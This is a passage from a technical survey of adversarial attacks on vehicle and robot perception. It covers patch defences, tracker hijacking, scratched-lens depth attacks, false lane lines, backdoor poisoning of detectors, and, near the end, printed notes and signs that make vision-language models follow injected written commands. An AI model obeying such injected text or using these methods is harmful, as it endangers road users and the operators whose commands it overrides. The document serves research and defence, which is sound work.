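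Against one strong attack using a single patch per picture, NutNet kept Faster R-CNN's average precision at 86 percent, compared with 71 percent for ObjectSeeker and 44 percent with no defence. NutNet is not necessarily safer against an attacker who studies it. When Zheng and colleagues designed attacks around each defence, they easily bypassed SAC, which uses a trained network to outline patches. LGS looks for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and an attacker can evade it by adding a smoothness term to the loss.

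PAD performed well, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to its large segmentation model, which makes a useful gradient hard to compute. This is a weak reason for confidence, because an attacker can also search without gradients, as Zimmer and colleagues did with near-infrared light.

In the benchmark, a strong abstract patch did more damage than a natural-looking one even with NutNet running. Average precision was 68.0 percent under the abstract patch and 80.5 percent under the natural-looking one. NutNet raised average precision by 31 points against the abstract patch and by only 7 against the natural-looking one. Natural-looking patches have a reputation for evading removal, but this one also did much less damage to begin with.

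*DisPatch* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) tests a defence against both hiding and phantoms. (This is not the team whose generated pictures fooled production cars.) The method redraws the picture with a diffusion model, a network that generates realistic images. It divides the picture into a 32 by 32 checkerboard, fills in half the squares using the other half as context, then does the reverse. It sorts the pixels into two groups by how much they changed and uses the redrawn version only for the group that changed more. A patch tends to fall into that group because the diffusion model has learned to produce ordinary images.

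In the hiding tests, every person in each picture had a patch on them. The phantom tests used 873 photographs of printed patches. Each patch was designed to make a detector report one class of object, but a false report of any class at the patch counts as a success in the table.

| Defence | Hiding: average precision under attack (%) | Phantoms: attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 42.4 |
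| SAC | 70.1 | 41.1 |
| Jedi | 83.4 | 33.7 |
| NutNet | 81.2 | 25.0 |
| PAD | 87.2 | 33.8 |
| DisPatch | 89.3 | 24.8 |

PAD is much better than NutNet against hiding and clearly worse against phantoms. It found the patches in the example pictures but replaced them with black pixels, which some detectors reported as objects. On the detector SSD, SAC raised the success rate of phantoms from 31.5 to 43.7 percent. A defence can reveal a hidden person just by destroying the pattern, but to remove a phantom it must also replace the pattern with something the detector ignores.

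ObjectSeeker did badly in the hiding tests, where pictures with several people violated its assumption that there is only one patch. On the two detectors it could run with, it lowered average precision from about 70 percent to 50. The share of people found also dropped. ObjectSeeker only adds boxes, so that shouldn't happen at an unchanged threshold, and some of the decline probably comes from its settings in the test.

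Ma and colleagues also attached a printed patch to a person. The patch hid the person from YOLOv3 in 80 to 100 percent of frames, depending on the light, and in 17 to 26 percent with DisPatch running. A person counted as hidden if the detector's confidence was 0.9 or lower, which is lenient towards the attacker.

They then assumed an attacker who knows the defence and adds a second term to the loss to make the patch survive redrawing unchanged. The new patches evaded DisPatch more often but no longer hid people well, and average precision with the defence on stayed at about 90 percent for the same type of patch. This is good evidence that DisPatch works against hiding attacks on one detector. They didn't repeat the test for phantoms, and they tried only three weights for the second term, none below 0.5, so a lighter weight might have balanced the two aims better.

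DisPatch takes 0.32 seconds per image, during which a car at 30 mph travels more than four metres. This delay limits where it is useful, and Ma and colleagues recommend it for recorded surveillance video.

### Checks against convincing phantoms

The phantoms in those tests were abstract patterns. A good picture of a pedestrian is ordinary image content, so a method that detects unusual regions is unlikely to remove it.

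Depth and context checks work better against such pictures, although depth checks help little with signs and context checks help little with a poster at a junction. An attacker who knows about a check can also design around it. Ma and colleagues cite an attack by Yin and colleagues (2022) whose false objects evade checks on whether the objects in a scene belong together.

A second sensor can supply the missing evidence, unless the attacker deceives both. Khan and colleagues report that the research they reviewed lacks defences that account for consistency between sensors.

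### Agreement over time and between cameras

Objects behave consistently from one moment to the next, and a wrong label can break that consistency. Man and colleagues (2023, "That person moves like a car...") used this to detect misclassification attacks. The method suits moving objects but offers little for road signs, since a stop sign and a speed-limit sign both stand still.

*AD²* presents a small network that compares images from three cameras with overlapping views, and compares each frame with the previous one. The network had to recognise three attacks in a driving simulator: blur caused by sound, coloured strips caused by electromagnetic interference, and a faint digital change that makes a detector report many objects that aren't there. It classified all 4,450 test examples correctly, taking a fraction of a millisecond for each.

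The test was fairly easy. The network had trained on the same three attacks, and an older method also reached 98.1 percent. Methods trained only on normal pictures detected the blur but missed every ghost-object picture. The study assumes the attacker doesn't know about the detector, and argues that adapting to it would require very precise sound or radio signals. This is plausible for the two attacks on the sensor but doesn't apply to the digital one.

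Checking for consistency between consecutive frames or neighbouring cameras is best suited to attacks on the sensor. A printed patch on a sign looks much the same in all of them, so the check may miss it.

### Checks on the laser pulses

Sensor-level defences for LiDAR are just as specific to one goal. Random pulse timing protects mainly against phantom objects, because Sato and colleagues' removal attack works without predicting the pulses. Pulse fingerprints could help against both phantoms and removal, but adaptive attacks have defeated the commercial versions. Even the 2026 chip that also varies pulse strength lost about a quarter of the point cloud under attack, which matters most if the missing points belong to a pedestrian.

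### The risk of deleting something real

Patch removal discards part of the picture, and phantom checks discard part of the detector's list, so both can lose real objects, a risk that ObjectSeeker avoids. When Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches, PAD did worse than many of the methods it had beaten on stored images. It found and removed patches, but it also tended to mistake people for patches and erase them. An attacker might exploit the same weakness. If a car rejects signs that look out of place, making a real stop sign look out of place will hide it from the car.

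## Which attacks does the classification fail to describe?

The classification covers hiding, misclassification and phantom attacks, which change whether a detector reports an object or what label it gives. It does not describe attacks that corrupt only an object's reported position, attacks that change the model instead of the scene, or attacks on systems that do not produce a list of objects.

### Right object, wrong place

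The rules given earlier have no accurate description for a misplaced box, such as one that puts a real car in the wrong lane. An object counts as reported if a box with the right label overlaps it with an intersection over union of at least 0.5. Shifting a box sideways by a third of its width lowers this value to exactly 0.5, so a smaller shift counts as no error. A larger shift counts as two errors, a hidden car and a phantom car beside it.

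Small shifts matter because a tracker estimates an object's speed and direction from them. Jia and colleagues exploited this in a 2019 attack they called tracker hijacking. Their perturbation removes a car's true box and creates a similar one slightly to the side, shifted as far as possible while the tracker still matches it to the car's existing track.

Suppose a car's box is 100 pixels wide and stationary in the picture, and the tracker matches boxes that overlap by at least 0.3. A false box 40 pixels to the left overlaps the old one by 60/140, or 0.43, so the tracker matches it to the car. If the tracker treated the whole shift as movement, it would predict a box another 40 pixels to the left in the next frame. That box would overlap the real car by only 20/180, or 0.11, so a correct detection would no longer match the track. Real trackers treat only part of a sudden shift as movement,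 so one false box does not always break the match.

The error outlasts the attack, because the tracker keeps the stray track for a while and needs several detections to start a new one for the real car. At the settings Jia and colleagues used, the stray track lasts ten times as long as the real car goes untracked. In a "move-in" attack, a parked car seems to pull out into the road, and the car behind brakes. In a "move-out" attack, the car ahead seems to leave the lane, and the car behind may hit it.

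On 20 clips of road video, hijacking succeeded nearly every time when the attack fooled the detector as intended in three consecutive frames, while attacks that only removed the box succeeded at most 25 percent of the time. Fooling the detector as intended is hard because the false box has to appear in the right place. *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the older method was only about a quarter as successful as its own. The newer method first searches for the best position for a patch on the car, then optimises the patch with one loss for the boxes' scores and another for the false box's position and shape.

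The attack succeeded 98.1 percent of the time on two driving datasets and 77.5 percent with a patch on the back of a real car. In a simulator running Baidu Apollo, it caused collisions or needless emergency stops in 81.3 percent of cases on average. The attacker had to know the detector's parameters but not the tracking algorithm.

### Wrong distances

A perception system can place an object's bounding box correctly in the image and still misjudge the object's distance. Some systems estimate distance from a single image, using cues such as an object's outline and where it meets the ground. In 2024, *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* reported errors of more than seven metres for a car that was seven metres from the camera. *Adversarial Manhole* (2024) reported a 43 percent relative error from a patch disguised as a manhole cover.

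He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, changed the estimated distance with scratches on a camera's front cover. The scratches have little effect until a bright light, such as another car's headlights, hits them and makes a streak in the picture. The team searched for scratches that would shift one vehicle's distance in a chosen direction throughout a sequence of frames, and measured

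change in relative error = (distance with scratch − distance without scratch) / true distance

In recorded night scenes, the largest average changes in estimated distance were −32 percent for the model md4all and +36 percent for the model DCPI-Depth. Both models already overestimated distances, so these changes differ from the total errors. For a car 30 metres away, the averages imply that md4all's estimate would fall from about 34 metres to 24, and DCPI-Depth's would rise from about 31 metres to 42. Random scratches changed the estimates by only 3 and 6 percent.

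An attacker has to make the scratches before knowing which cars the camera will record. On new scenes and vehicles at similar distances and angles, optimised scratches kept 24 to 92 percent of their effect, depending on the model, the time of day and the direction of the shift.

The scratches had less effect on detectors that output three-dimensional boxes, where the largest average shift was 8.5 percent. At night these detectors missed fewer than 1 percent of the vehicles, so almost all of the error was in distance. But in a physical test with headlights pointing straight at the camera, the detector missed the car every time, compared with 6.1 percent of the time through a clean cover. The same scratch can therefore cause a detector to misjudge a car's distance or miss the car entirely, depending on the angle.

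Placement is easier to decide. A second camera next to the scratched one would record no streak, so the perturbation is on the sensor. The light that forms the streak comes from the scene, but the attacker doesn't supply it, whereas an attacker using TPatch has to supply both the patch and the sound.

Some researchers stretch the existing terms to cover distance. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, who are not the Zhao team that attacked stop signs in 2019, computed a pattern for a whole car. They attacked stereo systems, which estimate distance from how far an object shifts between the pictures of two cameras. Earlier attacks pushed the car's estimated distance towards infinity, which left its outline visible in the system's depth map. The new pattern gives the car the depth of its surroundings instead, by minimising

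(d_upper − b_upper)² + (d_lower − b_lower)²

where d is the average estimated depth of each part of the car and b is the depth of the background around it. The two parts need separate targets because the road beside the wheels is much closer than whatever surrounds the roof.

On five stereo models, the pattern scored between 0.62 and 0.76 on the team's measure of system-level effect. Normal paint scored 0, and two older patch attacks scored at most 0.17. The team calls this an advanced hiding attack, which is reasonable if a car finds obstacles only from the depth map. The team also describes an "appearing attack", which makes the car seem very close so that other vehicles brake. That name is misleading because the attack falsifies only the distance of a real car.

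### False lanes

A lane-centring system keeps a car between the lines it detects. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) disguises a perturbation as a dirty road repair. Any lane lines the patch covers must look the same as before, and the dirt must be darker than the lines. The attacker tries to make the system misjudge where the existing lane runs, without painting a new one.

Drawing a false line is simpler. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes how a few small stickers, placed where the road had no lane line, led a Tesla Model S into the adjacent lane. The paper reports that this attack is less effective than the dirty patch, but describes it as the more serious weakness because it is so easy to carry out.

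*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) replaces stickers with strips of sunlight inside a shadow, which lane detectors mistake for paint. In simulations with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, a single false line never caused a violation, because the car relied on the real line or the kerb instead. Two parallel strips formed a complete false lane, which the car followed. The violation rate reached 100 percent in two of three scenarios, a missed left turn and a drift into oncoming traffic. In a field test, a Honda Civic running openpilot left its lane and hit cardboard barriers.

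Sunlight and stickers create phantoms in the ordinary sense, since they make the system detect a line where there is none. The dirty patch differs because it makes the system misplace a lane whose lines are real.

### Is a wrong location a fourth goal?

Khan and colleagues' review includes an extra goal, "move-in, move-out", defined as shifting a tracker's box. They assign it to six studies: three on lanes and one each on depth, tracking and predicted trajectories. The definition doesn't fit most of these, because a lane detector, for example, has no tracked box to shift. They also code depth attacks inconsistently, listing one as move-in, move-out and two as hiding.

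A broader definition follows from Chow and colleagues' scheme. Its three goals use the objectness and class parts of a detector's training loss, but none uses the part that concerns position. A displacement attack would fill that gap. The system still reports the object with the right label, but its position, distance or speed is wrong by more than a stated tolerance. This definition covers hijacked tracks, scratched lenses, dirty road patches and the false radar speeds described earlier.

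The tolerance has to depend on the task. In the strongest physical result for the scratches, a car at about 20 metres seemed to be at about 26. A six-metre error could cause a collision if the following car is braking, but may not matter to a system that counts traffic.

Displacement is worth adding as a fourth goal because it matters for defence. ObjectSeeker's default guarantee requires only some overlap between the reported box and the object, so a badly displaced box can satisfy it. Displacement is arguably redundant for a car's planning software, which mainly has to determine whether something is in its lane. For that purpose, moving a car out of the lane is equivalent to hiding it, and moving one in is equivalent to creating a phantom. Adding displacement would still leave out the delay caused by floods of false boxes.

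### Changes to the model or the data

A backdoor is a hidden fault that an attacker puts into a model during training. The attacker adds examples in which some ordinary object, the trigger, appears together with a wrong answer. Training then minimises

average of J(f(x), y) over clean examples + average of J(f(x with trigger), t) over poisoned examples

where y is the correct answer and t is the attacker's. The first term keeps the model accurate when the trigger is absent, so ordinary tests don't reveal the fault. The second makes the model give the attacker's answer when the trigger is in view.

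Khan and colleagues list three studies that poison training data. One uses traffic cones as the trigger to mislead a lane detector, and the other two hide objects from LiDAR systems. The placement axis would classify the cone as a perturbation elsewhere in the frame, which is true but unhelpful, because the cone has no computed pattern and would not affect a clean model. The attacker needed access to the training data, perhaps years earlier, and road workers could later trigger the fault by accident. Khan and colleagues partly capture this by classing poisoning as an attack on processing, but their two placement classes do not cover it.

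A purely digital perturbation has no physical placement. In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) computed one faint pattern for each of 14 driving videos and added it to every frame. They attacked end-to-end driving models, in which one network turns camera images directly into driving commands. They optimized for steering and speed errors together, adjusting the weights so that neither dominated. The average steering error was 29.2 degrees on one model, 25.6 on another and 3.5 on a third. Average speed errors ranged from 11 to 22 km/h.

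These numbers come from existing videos, so a wrong steering command never changed what the camera recorded next. Each perturbation is universal only within one driving scene, where it works on most frames. The attacker also knows the model's parameters. Anyone who can alter every frame inside a car could probably alter its steering commands too, so the experiment is better evidence of the models' sensitivity than of a likely attack.

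### When the output is an action

The three goals also don't fully describe attacks on end-to-end models, because these models don't have to report any objects. If such a model brakes for no reason, nobody can tell from its output whether it detected a phantom pedestrian, misread a sign or did neither.

Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, define the error by the planned path instead. If y is the normal trajectory and y′ the trajectory under attack, they require

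‖y′ − y‖ > ε

for a chosen threshold ε. This works for any model that plans a path, but it treats a needless stop and a swerve into oncoming traffic as the same error if the two deviations are equally large. Wong and colleagues kept stopping and steering apart, which matters because only their stopping patches worked on the complete driving agents.

Robots raise the same problem. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) presents a universal patch meant to transfer between such models. The patch in *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) disrupts the robot's handling of whichever object it lies under, so the attacker can change targets by moving the same patch.

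The researchers optimised the patch against the model's internal values just before the action is computed, so that it would work across tasks that need different movements. They tested it on five robot-control models. The patch sits elsewhere in the frame, like the printed backgrounds under the model aeroplanes. None of the three goals describes the result, because the robot fails at a task without reporting a wrong object.

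### Text that the model reads correctly

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, can also plan actions for robots and vehicles. These models read any text in view, so an attacker can use text to give them instructions.

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, photographed a table with plastic fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note. They asked three models which item a robot should pick up and where it should put it. They combined 20 misleading notes and one harmless note with three commands and three layouts, and repeated each combination ten times per model, for 5,670 trials in all. An attack succeeded if the model chose what the note called for. The table gives success rates in percent.

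| Operator's command | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the basket | 19.2 | 21.3 | 5.2 |
| Names the item and the basket | 30.0 | 25.7 | 2.8 |
| States the full sorting rule | 31.8 | 41.2 | 7.0 |
| All commands | 27.0 | 29.4 | 5.0 |

More detailed instructions did not protect the models, and stating the full rule gave the attacker the highest success rate on all three. The models only planned from photographs, so no robot carried out the wrong action. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are now old, so these rates may not hold for their successors.

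In 99.9 percent of the successful attacks, the model's written explanation mentioned the note. This suggests that the model read the text correctly and then treated it as an instruction. The picture contained no hidden object, phantom or wrong label, so the failure fits none of the three goals, and it isn't displacement either.

Text can also cause an ordinary misclassification. Samarakoon and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which words laid over an image overrode a model's classification of it. The existing grid therefore covers words that make a model mislabel an object, but not commands that the model reads and follows.

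The appearance of the text matters as well as its meaning. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) searched over a sign's wording, colour, font, size and position together. In one example, a driving model correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign reading "Proceed", but drove on when the same word appeared in different colours. The highest success rates were 95.5 percent for object tracking from a drone, 81.8 percent for driving and 72.8 percent for drone landing. On a real robotic vehicle, the rate reached at least 87 percent. The attacker needed no access to the models' parameters but knew the task and the models' standing instructions.

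Ignoring all text would stop these attacks, and masking it stopped every attack in the sorting experiment, but a robot may need to read labels and a car has to obey signs. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) gives two examples from driving. In one, a model told to drive ahead turned right because a billboard read "TURN RIGHT". In the other, the model was told to drive forward and went past a "Road Closed" sign. The model needs to judge which text to obey, which is a different task from recognising what is in the picture.

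### Extending the classification

Researchers could add goals, classify attacks by their effect on the system's actions, or use the existing goals only for detectors. The table applies the first two options to attacks from this section.

| Attack | Original three goals | With displacement added | Effect on action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the car ahead out of the lane | Hiding and phantom, or no error | Displacement | Fails to brake |
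| Scratched lens that makes a car seem farther away | None | Displacement | May brake too late |
| Two strips of sunlight | Phantom | Phantom | Leaves the lane |
| Stopping patch on an end-to-end agent | None | None | Stops needlessly |
| Patch under a robot's target object | None | None | Fails the task |
| Misleading note | None | None | Uses the wrong basket |

Only the last column, action, has an entry for every attack, but action is a poor basis for the whole classification. In the simulations described earlier, whether a car ran a hidden stop sign depended heavily on its speed, although the detector made the same kind of error at every speed. A surveillance camera may take no action at all. An engineer repairing a detector also needs to know which part of its output was wrong.

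It makes more sense to use four goals for systems that report objects and to record any effect on action separately. For end-to-end models, the action may be the only observable result. For planners that use language, researchers should also record whether the model described the scene correctly, because better object recognition would not stop a model from following a written instruction it has already read. The model's explanation is useful evidence, though it may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

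The placement axis also needs an entry for what the attacker changed: the scene, the sensor or its signal, the data after the sensor, or the model itself. A backdoor attack triggered by a cone would then count as a change to the model, with its trigger elsewhere in the frame.
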